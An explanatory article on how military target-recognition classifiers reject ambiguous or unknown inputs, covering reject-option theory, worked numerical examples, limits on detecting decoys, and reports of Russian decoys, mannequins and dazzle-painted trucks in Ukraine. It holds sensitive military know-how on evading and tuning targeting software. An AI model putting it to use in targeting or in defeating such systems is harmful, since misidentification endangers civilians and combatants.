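# Rejecting ambiguous targets and rejecting unknown ones in military recognition systems

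## Two reasons for a recognition system to withhold a label

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find objects of military interest in sensor data and name their type from a fixed list. The software should withhold a label in two cases. The first is when an image fits more than one listed type, such as a blurred vehicle that could be either a tank or a self-propelled howitzer. The second is when the vehicle's type is not on the list and was absent from the training data, even if the image is sharp. A test that detects the first case can easily miss the second.

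### From sensor image to class probabilities

Many recognition systems use images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes gathered along a flight path and so works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to a 1993 proposal by Lincoln Laboratory. The design has three stages. Pre-screening searches a large scene and discards areas that plainly hold no target. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and removes false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification extracts features from each remaining patch, such as the arrangement of its strongest radar reflections, and assigns a target type.

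A recognition system withholds labels at the classification stage. Earlier stages can remove rocks and trees, but a tractor or an unfamiliar armoured vehicle will often pass them, so the classifier has to handle objects that don't belong to any of the classes its developers listed.

Such systems are already at work in the war in Ukraine. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, put the range of target recognition on Ukrainian drones at about 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Ukraine's Defence Ministry reported in 2025 that Avengers, its platform for analysing drone video, could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in the streams, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*

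For each patch the classifier computes one score per listed type. In a neural network these scores are raw numbers with no natural unit, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

probability of type 1 = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

Softmax converts a classifier's scores into probabilities that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a tank, a personnel carrier and a truck become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. The largest probability, here 0.67, is the classifier's confidence.

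The simplest recognition system reports the most probable type, however low its probability. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, calls this a forced decision. The list of types has no entry for "something else", so the system gives an unlisted vehicle one of the listed names.

Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, explain that a linear classifier with two classes divides the space of possible measurements into two infinitely large regions, although the training examples may fill only a small part of each. Anything that belongs to neither class still falls in one of these regions and gets its label. The researchers wanted a recogniser that would identify the C-130 transport aircraft and reject the P-3 and the Il-38, which also have four turboprop engines.

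### Ambiguity and novelty

A known class is one with labelled examples in the training data. Ambiguity rejection means withholding a label because two or more known classes fit the input about equally well, as with the blurred vehicle. Novelty rejection means withholding a label because no known class fits the input, as with the sharp but unfamiliar vehicle.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), uses the same two categories and covers the causes of each. Ambiguity can arise because the classes overlap in the features that the system measures, perhaps because the feature that would separate them is missing. It can also arise because the model is too simple to follow the true boundary between the classes. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. The survey's ambiguity category is a little wider than the definition above,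 since it includes any region where the model gets the known classes wrong.

Novelty has other causes. No training set contains every situation, sensors break, the world changes after training ends, and an adversary may construct an input to mislead the classifier. New data can help a great deal with novelty, because a vehicle missing from the training set becomes a known class once developers have collected and labelled enough images of it.

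The two rejections also use different quantities. Ambiguity depends on the probability of each class given the input, which an ordinary classifier estimates. Novelty depends on how common such an input was in the training data, whatever its class. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that most classifiers that learn only the boundaries between classes contain no information about how common an input is, while a model of the training data's density alone usually cannot distinguish the classes. A designer who wants both rejections therefore needs both kinds of information, from one model or two.

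The two kinds of rejection also lead to different next steps. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, describe every output as a set of classes. An ordinary label is a set with one class, an ambiguity rejection is a set with several, and a novelty rejection is an empty set. An operator can act on a shortlist such as "tank or howitzer". A second pass from another angle may show which it is, or the operator may not need to know if the rules would treat both the same way.

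When the system returns an empty set of labels for an unfamiliar vehicle, a better picture will not supply the missing name, so a person has to identify the vehicle using knowledge from outside the system. Developers can also check whether the rejected inputs form groups that could be added to the list as new classes.

Both definitions depend on how the vehicle's image relates to the training data, not on what the vehicle is. The system may reject a listed tank as novel if a faulty sensor makes it look like nothing in the training set. It may reject an unlisted vehicle as ambiguous if its image happens to fall halfway between those of two listed vehicles. If every training image was sharp, blur is also unfamiliar, so the system could reasonably reject the blurred vehicle on both grounds.

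### Where the distinction came from

C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in 1957 and worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under his rule, a system withholds a label when the largest class probability falls below a threshold. The rule assumes that the list of classes is complete.

Dubuisson and Masson dropped that assumption in a 1993 paper on decision rules with incomplete knowledge about classes. They kept Chow's rejection of inputs that lie between classes, calling it ambiguity reject, and added a distance reject for inputs that lie far from all of them. The distance reject has its own threshold on the mixture density, which is the sum of the measurement's probability densities under each known class, weighted by how common each class is. A low mixture density means that the known classes together would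 rarely produce such a measurement.

Dubuisson's later work on car exhausts shows why an engineer might want both kinds of rejection. In *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) had data from a fresh converter and one aged to the legal emission limit, but nothing in between, because ageing more converters on a test bench cost too much. Their system withheld a label as ambiguous when neither class reached a probability of 0.7, and as unknown when the density fell below 0.02. They noted that Chow's rule alone cannot detect unknown classes, and a half-worn converter belonged to a class for which they had no examples. They preferred rejecting it to calling it good, even though it was still within the limit.

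### Different names for the same two things

Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and the US Air Force have each developed their own vocabulary.

| Field | Two or more known classes fit | No known class fits |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical pattern recognition | Ambiguity reject | Distance reject |
| Machine learning | Ambiguity rejection, learning to reject, selective prediction | Novelty rejection, out-of-distribution detection |
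| US Air Force research | Non-declaration (NDEC) | Out-of-library (OOL) |

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) separates two forms of ambiguity rejection in machine learning by what the designer must specify. In learning to reject, the designer assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake and to each rejection. In selective prediction, the designer either fixes the share of inputs that must receive a label and minimises the errors among them, or fixes a tolerable error rate and has the system label as many inputs as possible without exceeding it.

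Open-set recognition involves more than novelty rejection. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as correctly classifying inputs from known classes and also detecting and rejecting those from unknown ones. "Reject option" on its own can mean Chow's rule or either kind of rejection, depending on the writer.

The military literature calls an object that resembles a target but is not one a confuser. A known confuser appears in training as an example to reject, and an unseen confuser does not appear in training. Bapst and colleagues call these "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" classes. More generally, an unseen class is any class that has no examples in the training data and turns up in use.

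### A small numerical example

An invented example with one measurement is enough to show how the tests behave. Suppose the sensor yields a single number x for each vehicle, and the system knows two equally common classes, A and B. Readings from each class follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The notation N(4,1) means a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is 1.

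| Class | In the training data? | Distribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | N(0,1) |
| B | Yes | N(4,1) |
| Near unseen class | No | N(5,1) |
| Far unseen class | No | N(10,1) |

About 95% of readings from a normal distribution fall within two standard deviations of the mean. Class A therefore lies mostly between −2 and 2, and class B mostly between 2 and 6. A reading of exactly 2 is the counterpart of the blurred vehicle, because A and B account for it equally well.

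The far unseen class is centred six standard deviations above the mean of B, where the known classes almost never produce readings. It represents an object unlike anything on the list. The near unseen class is centred only one standard deviation above the mean of B, so B could easily have produced most of its readings. It represents a new variant of a listed vehicle, or a good copy of one.

Recognition is harder in real systems, where developers have to estimate the distributions from a limited set of examples. Bapst and colleagues described each aircraft image with either 576 or 2,304 numbers, depending on the setting. In the invented case, the distributions of A and B are known exactly, so any failure comes from the test itself and not from a shortage of data.

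### Four measures

A hypothetical trial uses 1,000 images from known classes and 200 from unseen classes. The system labels 900 of the known-class images and gets 18 of those labels wrong. It also labels 50 of the unseen-class images.

Coverage is the share of inputs from known classes that receive a label, here 90%. A designer can nearly always make a system look more accurate by having it label only the easiest inputs, but doing so lowers coverage.

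Selective risk is the share of issued labels that are wrong. For vehicles of known classes, it is 18 in 900, or 2%. The 50 labels issued for unseen vehicles are also wrong, because the system had no correct label for them, and including them raises the selective risk to 68 in 950, or about 7%. Measuring selective risk on known classes alone can therefore greatly understate the risk for a system that will also encounter unknown ones.

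The false acceptance rate is the share of inputs from unseen classes that receive a known label. Here it is 50 in 200, or 25%. Unlike selective risk over the whole trial, this rate does not depend on how many unseen vehicles the trial includes, though it does depend on which ones.

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an input is. Its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that it ranks a random unseen-class input as more novel than a random known-class input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trial has 200,000 such pairs, so a score that ordered 180,000 of them correctly, with no ties, would have an AUROC of 0.9. Calculating AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. However, the builder of a finished system must still choose a threshold, and a poor choice can produce a high false acceptance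 rate even when the AUROC is high.

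## Deciding how variants, decoys and civilian look-alikes should be treated

A novelty test measures how unfamiliar an object looks, but whether the system should withhold a label from an unfamiliar object depends on what the operators will do with the label. The builder therefore has to decide the correct output for each kind of object before choosing a score or a threshold. Otherwise nobody can count the system's errors, because the same output can be right for one mission and wrong for another.

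### Sorting objects by the output wanted

The right treatment depends most on the user when the object is a new variant of a listed vehicle. Suppose the training data include a tank, and its manufacturer then fits a different turret. A unit counting armoured vehicles wants the label "tank", because it would miss one if the system rejected the vehicle. An analyst watching for new equipment wants a flag, because the label "tank" alone wouldn't show the change. A system that labels both general class and exact type can sometimes serve both users by reporting "tank, exact type unfamiliar".

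The choice also determines how developers score a trial. If the variant belongs under its parent class, it counts as a known-class input, and rejecting it lowers coverage. If the mission requires distinguishing the variant from its parent class, it counts as an unseen class, and labeling it "tank" is a false acceptance. Developers who hold variants out of training, as many do with the MSTAR collection of radar images, have to make this choice before scoring.

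A civilian look-alike, such as a tractor or a commercial lorry, should never receive a target's label. "Unknown" is acceptable, but "civilian lorry" is better because an operator who reads "unknown" may still suspect a new weapon.

Even a low false acceptance rate can do great harm here, because civilian vehicles often far outnumber military ones. Suppose 960 civilian lorries and 40 military lorries use a road. A system that correctly labels 90% of the military lorries and wrongly accepts 5% of the civilian ones as military produces 36 correct "military lorry" labels and 48 wrong ones. This means 57% of those labels are on civilian vehicles.

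Some civilian look-alikes are essentially the same vehicle as their military counterparts. KAMAZ builds lorries for both civilian hauliers and the Russian army, and two vehicles on the same chassis may differ only in paint and cargo. If the difference does not show in the image, a sharper image will not help, and the decision has to rest on other information.

Decoys are harder still, because they are designed to fool the people and software that see them. The ideal output is "decoy", but a decoy is not always harmless. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published a breakdown of a Russian drone shaped like the Shahed-136 attack drone but much smaller. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new decoy drone is all Chinese parts*, it serves mainly as a false target but can also carry a warhead of up to 15 kg. The War Zone's *New Russian drone made completely of Chinese components*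 covered the same breakdown and noted that the outlet could not independently verify the claims. If the claims are right, a system that classified this drone as a decoy and removed it from the operator's screen would make a dangerous mistake.

Treating every decoy as a real threat is expensive too. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia launches alongside armed ones, with radar signatures so similar to a Shahed's that defenders have to treat them as threats. Maurin puts their price below $10,000 each, and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

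Damage, fresh paint or added armour can make a listed vehicle look unfamiliar without changing what it is. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the correct labels stay the same. The system should still output the vehicle's original class. A novelty test may well reject the vehicle because it looks unfamiliar, which is an error, though often a tolerable one if a person then looks at the picture.

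Identifying a vehicle's class also does not show whether the vehicle works. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (December 2026) cites a spokesperson for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade, who said Russian troops camouflaged a damaged tank to pass for the one that had been firing, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby. "Tank" is the correct label for both, so if operators need to know whether a tank works, the system has to estimate its condition separately.

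The builder must also decide what the system does with rejected objects. If it sends them to a person, an oddly painted truck gets more attention than a plain one, but if it drops them without reporting them, the paint hides the truck.

| Object | Output wanted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New variant, exact type unimportant | Parent class | A novelty test may reject it anyway |
| New variant, exact type important | Novelty flag, with the parent class if possible | It may look too much like its parent |
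| Civilian look-alike | "Civilian" if the system has such a class, otherwise a novelty flag | It may share a chassis with a military vehicle |
| Decoy | "Decoy" if the system has such a class, otherwise a flag for a person | A good copy produces the same measurements |
| Known vehicle, altered | Original class, with its condition assessed separately | Paint, damage or armour makes it look unfamiliar |

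### "Unseen" describes the training data

Adding labelled examples of a decoy to the training data changes the decoy from an unseen class to a known one. An image that could show either the real vehicle or the decoy is then an ambiguous input.

In the numerical example, class B follows N(4,1) and the near unseen class follows N(5,1). While the system knows only A and B, it labels a reading of 4.5 as B with almost complete confidence. If developers then collect examples of the near unseen class and add it as class C, as common as B, the same reading fits B and C equally well, and the classifier gives each a probability of about 50%.

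The two classes overlap as much as before, so a classifier that must choose between B and C will still get about 31% of each wrong. But the operator now sees "howitzer or decoy" instead of a confident "howitzer", and so knows that the object may be a decoy.

More training examples help most when the sensor picks up a real difference that the classifier has not learned to use. The trucks that Russia began painting with vivid stripes in 2026 may be such a case. In Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expected any one paint job to work only briefly, because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. Maurin similarly hypothesises that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. But training on known confusers does not make the next design familiar,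 and an opponent can change the design.

### The limit that a good copy sets

Some decoys would defeat any detector. Consider one that computes features from the sensor data and flags an object when those features fall in some region R. Its detection rate is the share of decoys it flags, written Q(R). Its false-flag rate is the share of genuine vehicles it flags, written P(R). Then

detection rate − false-flag rate = Q(R) − P(R) ≤ TV(P, Q)

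TV(P, Q), the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, is defined as the largest gap between Q(R) and P(R) over all regions R, so the inequality follows. The distance also equals half the area between the two density curves. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

The bound holds for every algorithm, however much data or computing power its developers have. If a decoy's measurements follow the same distribution as the real vehicle's, the distance is 0, and any detector flags decoys and genuine vehicles at the same rate, which is no better than flagging objects at random.

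Processing the sensor data can preserve or shrink the statistical distance between decoy data and real-target data, but can never increase it. Shrinking is a practical danger because a network trained only to tell tanks from trucks may discard the detail that separates a plastic tank from a steel one. The decoy may then be detectable from the image but not from the features the network extracts.

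Suppose the near unseen class in the numerical example is a decoy that imitates B, and we count false flags only on vehicles of class B. The two density curves cross at 4.5, halfway between their means. Flagging every reading above 4.5 catches 69% of the decoys but also flags 31% of the genuine vehicles. The difference, about 38 percentage points, is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference any rule can achieve.

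Few operators would accept false flags on 31% of genuine vehicles. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test for any fixed false-flag rate flags the readings where the decoy's density is highest relative to the genuine vehicle's. That ratio here is exp(x − 4.5), which rises with x, so the best test flags every reading above a cut-off.

Holding false flags at 5% requires a cut-off of 4 + 1.64 = 5.64. This is 0.64 standard deviations above the decoy's mean, and about 26% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the best possible test misses about 74% of the decoys.

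| False-flag rate on B | Cut-off | Best possible detection rate | Ceiling from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.33 | 9% | 39% |
| 5% | 5.64 | 26% | 43% |
| 10% | 5.28 | 39% | 48% |
| 31% | 4.50 | 69% | 69% |

The last column adds 38 points to the false-flag rate. The result is a valid ceiling on the detection rate in every row, but a detector can reach it only at the cut-off of 4.5. A builder who knows both distributions should calculate the best detection rate directly, since the ceiling is far too high at low false-flag rates. The AUROC can mislead in the same way, because its best possible value for this pair of classes is 0.76, which may look respectable beside a detection rate of 26%.

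A real novelty test will usually do worse, because the best test uses the decoy's distribution and the builder has no examples of the decoy. The builder therefore cannot tell whether the decoy's readings will fall above or below B's. A test that treats both sides equally flags readings below 2.04 and above 5.96. It has the same false-flag rate of 5% but catches only 17% of the decoys.

How much this matters depends on the earlier sorting. Suppose N(5,1) describes a new variant that belongs under B, and the system uses no novelty test. With a boundary at 2 between A and B, the system correctly labels 99.9% of the variants B. The overlap that keeps a decoy from being rejected is helpful when the mission requires a variant to be accepted under its parent class.

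Measuring an additional property raises the limit. If a thermal camera supplies an independent reading on which the decoy and the genuine vehicle differ by three standard deviations, the best combined test catches about 94% of decoys while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine vehicles. More frames from the same camera and angle usually help much less, because they largely repeat the same information.

### When a detector can learn from known classes alone

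The total variation limit applies even to a builder who knows both distributions exactly. A builder with examples of only the known classes faces a further difficulty, which theorists study as the learnability of out-of-distribution detection.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper by the same group, defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples of the known classes, gets as close as desired to the best rule available to it, even if that rule is imperfect. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unseen classes within a stated range.

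They proved that overlap between known and unseen classes can make this impossible. In the example, the best rule accepts everything if every vehicle that turns up belongs to B, but flags everything if almost every vehicle belongs to the near unseen class. The training set contains only B in both cases, so the algorithm has no information about which rule to produce.

Fang and colleagues start with two errors, the lowest that any rule achieves on known inputs and the lowest that any rule achieves on unseen ones. They average the two, weighting each by how common that kind of input is. Detection is learnable only if a single rule can match that average on the mixture of known and unseen inputs.

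A rule that accepts every vehicle makes no errors on B, and a rule that flags every vehicle makes none on the near unseen class, so the average of these two error rates is zero. But with equal numbers of each class, the best single rule is wrong on (1 − 0.38)/2, or 31%, of the vehicles, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

A detector may work very well in a particular case even though the theorem rules out a guarantee, because "not learnable" means only that no guarantee covers every case in the range. For example, normal curves never quite reach zero, so even the far unseen class, N(10,1), technically overlaps with B, and the theorem applies. Yet a detector that flags everything above 7 misses only about 0.1% of that class and wrongly flags about 0.1% of B.

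Removing the overlap is not enough to restore the guarantee. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for families of rules with limited complexity, which in practice include common neural networks. Known and unseen classes can interleave too intricately for any rule in such a family to separate them, so the algorithm again has to compromise without information on how common the unseen class will be.

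They also found that if the builder faces a limited number of possible known-class distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one rule can be close to the best both on the known classes and on every unseen class that might accompany them. For images, they conclude that detection is learnable when the unseen images differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style, which is the case for far unseen classes. They advise against expecting any one algorithm to work everywhere.

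Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that detection can be impossible even when the known and unseen classes do not overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The result held even with no restriction on the complexity of the rules and with the number of examples needed allowed to vary from one distribution to another. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many arrangements of the known and unseen classes, and no single rule handles them all well.

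The answer changes if the builder can be sure that every unseen class stays more than some distance τ from the known ones. The system can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest, and it will never accept an input from an unseen class. As training examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover the known classes, and false flags become rare.

Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detection is learnable without a minimum distance between the classes if they do not overlap and the density of either the known or the unseen inputs changes only gradually from point to point. If the known classes also fit inside a region of limited size, the builder can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough. That number may be impractically large when each image supplies hundreds of measurements.

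These results do not change the total variation limit on detecting a good decoy. A tractor may happen to differ from every listed tank, but a decoy maker tries to reduce that difference. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have helpful properties. That is plausible for tractors, but an opponent who chooses the unseen class can choose one without those properties.

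They add that detection can be learnable even for some overlapping classes if the builder knows in advance what share of inputs will come from unseen classes, because the algorithm then has a definite compromise to aim for. A military builder will seldom know that share, and it may change from one road to the next.

### What reports from Ukraine show

Accounts from Ukraine in 2026 describe decoys and altered vehicles in some detail but contain almost no direct evidence of how recognition software responds to them. Much of the commentary about AI is inferred from how the objects look.

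Inflatable equipment has received the most attention. According to an investigation by the British newspaper the Telegraph, summarised in InternetUA's *РФ закупила в Китаї надувних макетів військової техніки на $120 млн* (2026), Russia has imported about $120 million of goods from China under a customs code used by makers of inflatable decoys since the start of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) puts the figure at about €110 million and lists decoys of aircraft, helicopters, tanks, air-defence systems, guns and rocket launchers.

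The Telegraph's sum is a total for a customs code, and Life.ru's *Пушки, танки и бассейны* (2026) objects that it includes inflatable swimming pools. Life.ru receives money from Russia's digital ministry and has a reason to play the story down, but the objection is fair because a customs code can cover more than decoys. The reports support the claim that Russia buys inflatable decoys abroad better than they support any particular amount. Martelli (2026), in *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina*, notes that Ukraine has also used inflatables since the first months of the war.

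According to Brüggmann, some of the inflatables now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar. If so, a second sensor is less likely to distinguish them from real vehicles. InternetUA reports that Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence think tank, told the Telegraph that the decoys make Ukraine use up precision munitions. Neither account includes a trial of an automatic recogniser against an inflatable.

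Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports on photographs and videos from the Telegram channel Exilenova+ of mannequins that appeared in November. The mannequins wear military gear and are placed at improvised roadside positions in occupied territory, arranged to resemble the mobile teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". The footage is evidence that the mannequins exist, but it cannot establish why the troops put them there or whether any software mistook one for a soldier.

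A Russian account from the same month makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Lenta.ru's *Российский военный спасся от десятков дронов ВСУ благодаря одному предмету* (2026) repeats a report from the state news agency TASS that a soldier used a mannequin to survive an attack by more than 30 drones. Even if a mannequin did fool a human pilot, we can't infer from that how a classifier would treat one.

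The painted trucks are the closest thing to a test of novelty. The War Zone's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* identified Ural and KAMAZ lorries in at least two patterns, fairly straight zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. The white paint covered most of the dark green exterior, including the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from the patterns navies painted on ships in the First World War.

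The purpose of the paint is not certain. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which carries a France 24 report, traces the claim about AI to pro-Russian bloggers who began posting about the trucks in late May. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting". This is an informed judgement about intent and does not establish whether the paint works.

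Humphreys said in the Radionavigation Lab post that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution", so that they no longer resemble the images on which developers trained the classifier. A striped KAMAZ is still a known vehicle, so the classifier should label it "truck". If the system flagged it as novel instead, that would at least bring it to a person's attention. The paint helps its owner more if the software fails to detect the truck at all, because the system must detect an object before it can classify it or test it for novelty.

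According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), how well the stripes work also depends on the quality of the sensors, the sophistication of the algorithms and how drones combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. The article adds that the paint might reduce a truck's heat signature, or come with thermal camouflage. White stripes that change only the visible image would leave the thermal image much the same.

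None of these accounts compares detection rates for striped and plain trucks, which would settle the matter. Maurin acknowledges the same gap in his own case for deceiving automated classifiers, calling the effect "my proposal, not an observed result". Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) also notes that remote pilots still fly battlefield drones, so the person watching the video may still recognize a striped truck that confuses the software.

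## Setting the threshold for ambiguous inputs

An ambiguity threshold sets how confident a classifier must be before the system issues a label. A stricter threshold prevents more wrong labels but sends more images to an analyst or back for a second look, so the builder must decide how many rejections one avoided error is worth.

### Chow's rule

Chow assigned a penalty to each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and c for a rejection. If c is 0.1, one wrong label is as bad as ten rejections.

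For a given image, let p be the largest class probability. The most probable label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so issuing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Any less probable label would cost more on average. Rejecting the image costs c whatever the vehicle is, so rejection is cheaper when

1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c.

Choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each image also gives the lowest possible average loss. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so the system never rejects an image if c is 0.5 or more.

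The argument assumes that the probabilities are correct and that every input belongs to a known class. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that a builder can rarely know whether the probabilities are correct in real problems. On the second assumption, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives Chow's rule as the special case in which accepting an input from an unseen class carries no penalty.

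In the numerical example, where A and B are equally common, the probability of B given a reading x is 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − 2))). It reaches 0.9 at x = 2.55, and the probability of A reaches 0.9 at x = 1.45. With c = 0.1, the system therefore rejects readings between 1.45 and 2.55.

The rejection band contains 6.8% of readings from the known classes. Rejecting them reduces the share of wrong labels from 2.3% to about 0.6%. The average penalty per vehicle falls from 0.023 to 0.012, even though about three quarters of the rejected readings would have been labeled correctly.

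| Cost of a rejection, c | Readings rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 100% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.65 to 2.35 | 96% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.45 to 2.55 | 93% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.26 to 2.74 | 90% | 0.35% |
| 0.01 | 0.85 to 3.15 | 80% | 0.1% |

The first rejections prevent the most errors, a pattern that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes in Chow's trade-off generally. Here, rejecting the first 4% of images removes more than half of all errors, while going from 10% to 20% removes only another tenth. An image exactly at the threshold has probability c of being misclassified, so rejecting 100 more like it prevents about 20 errors when c is 0.2 but only one when c is 0.01.

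### Unequal mistakes and fixed limits

Mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one may be far worse than the reverse. The same reasoning works if the builder replaces 1 − p with the expected loss of the best label. Suppose calling a civilian lorry military has a loss of 10, calling a military lorry civilian has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of 0.5. If q is the probability that the lorry is civilian, the label "military" has an expected loss of 10q and the label "civilian" has an expected loss of 1 − q. The system should label the lorry military only when q is below 0.05, label it civilian only when q is above 0.5, and reject it otherwise.

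Costs like these are hard to state when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as missed launchers and minutes of an analyst's time. A builder can instead use selective prediction, fixing a limit on either selective risk or coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both versions lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected cost of the best label. Only the way of finding the threshold differs. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, used this approach for the US Air Force, choosing thresholds for combined radar sensors without assigning explicit costs to mistakes.

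A system can meet a cap on overall error and still misclassify every member of a rare class. On the road with 960 civilian and 40 military lorries, a system that called every lorry civilian would have an error rate of only 4% but would mislabel every military lorry. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) set a separate error limit for each of two classes and look for the fewest rejections that satisfy both.

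Suppose A is the civilian lorry and B the military one, and the rules allow the system to label at most 0.1% of A as B and at most 2% of B as A. Only 0.1% of readings from A exceed 3.09, and only 2% of readings from B fall below 1.95. The system therefore labels readings below 1.95 as A and readings above 3.09 as B, and rejects those in between. It rejects 2.5% of the civilian lorries and 16% of the military ones, so most of the extra work needed to protect civilian lorries is on military ones.

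### Correcting the probabilities

Neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose a network in the numerical example produces scores twice as far apart as they should be. Its confidence is 0.9 when the true probability is 0.75, and the rejected band shrinks to readings between 1.73 and 2.27. The system then rejects 3.1% of known inputs instead of 6.8%, and its selective risk is 1.2%, twice what the builder planned.

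A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the labels it gives with confidence 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores by one number, T, before the softmax. The builder chooses the T that best fits labelled images held out of training. With T = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The same T would exactly correct the overconfidence of the network above.

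Probability estimates need to be most accurate near the threshold, 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. A builder with few held-out images should therefore check calibration around the threshold first.

Calibration helps set the threshold correctly but does little to improve the choice of which images to reject. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the ranking of images by confidence unchanged, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking only slightly. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested this on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but hardly changed the trade-off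 between errors and coverage. Averaging five separately trained networks improved the trade-off most, because it changed which images ranked as least certain.

Calibration also depends on how common each class is. When A and B are equally common, a reading of 2.6 has a 92% probability of being B. If A is the civilian lorry on the road above and B the military one, the same reading has only a 31% probability of being B. A builder who knows each class's share of the traffic on a new road can correct for this by multiplying each class probability by the ratio of its new share to the share assumed in calibration, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If the new shares are unknown, the true probability at a nominal threshold of 0.9 may be quite different from 0.9.

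If errors in the probabilities remain, one threshold for all classes may not be the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) therefore proposed a separate threshold for each class. Setting each threshold requires enough labelled examples of its class, which can be hard to get for rare vehicles.

### Reading the threshold from a curve

A builder can also choose the threshold by measuring errors directly on labelled images not used in training or calibration. The builder accepts the images one at a time, from most to least confident, and records the coverage and selective risk after each. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, where each point corresponds to a threshold. The table above lists five points on the exact curve for the numerical example, and a builder with a risk limit of 0.6% would choose the one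 at 93% coverage.

If a confidence score ranked every wrong label below every right one, rejecting the lowest-scoring 2.3% of readings would remove all the errors. Rabanser and Papernot use this perfect ranking as a benchmark and attribute real classifiers' shortfall to causes including overlapping classes, too simple a model, poor ranking and limited data. In the numerical example, all of the shortfall comes from the overlap between A and B, so a better confidence score would not help, though a second sensor might.

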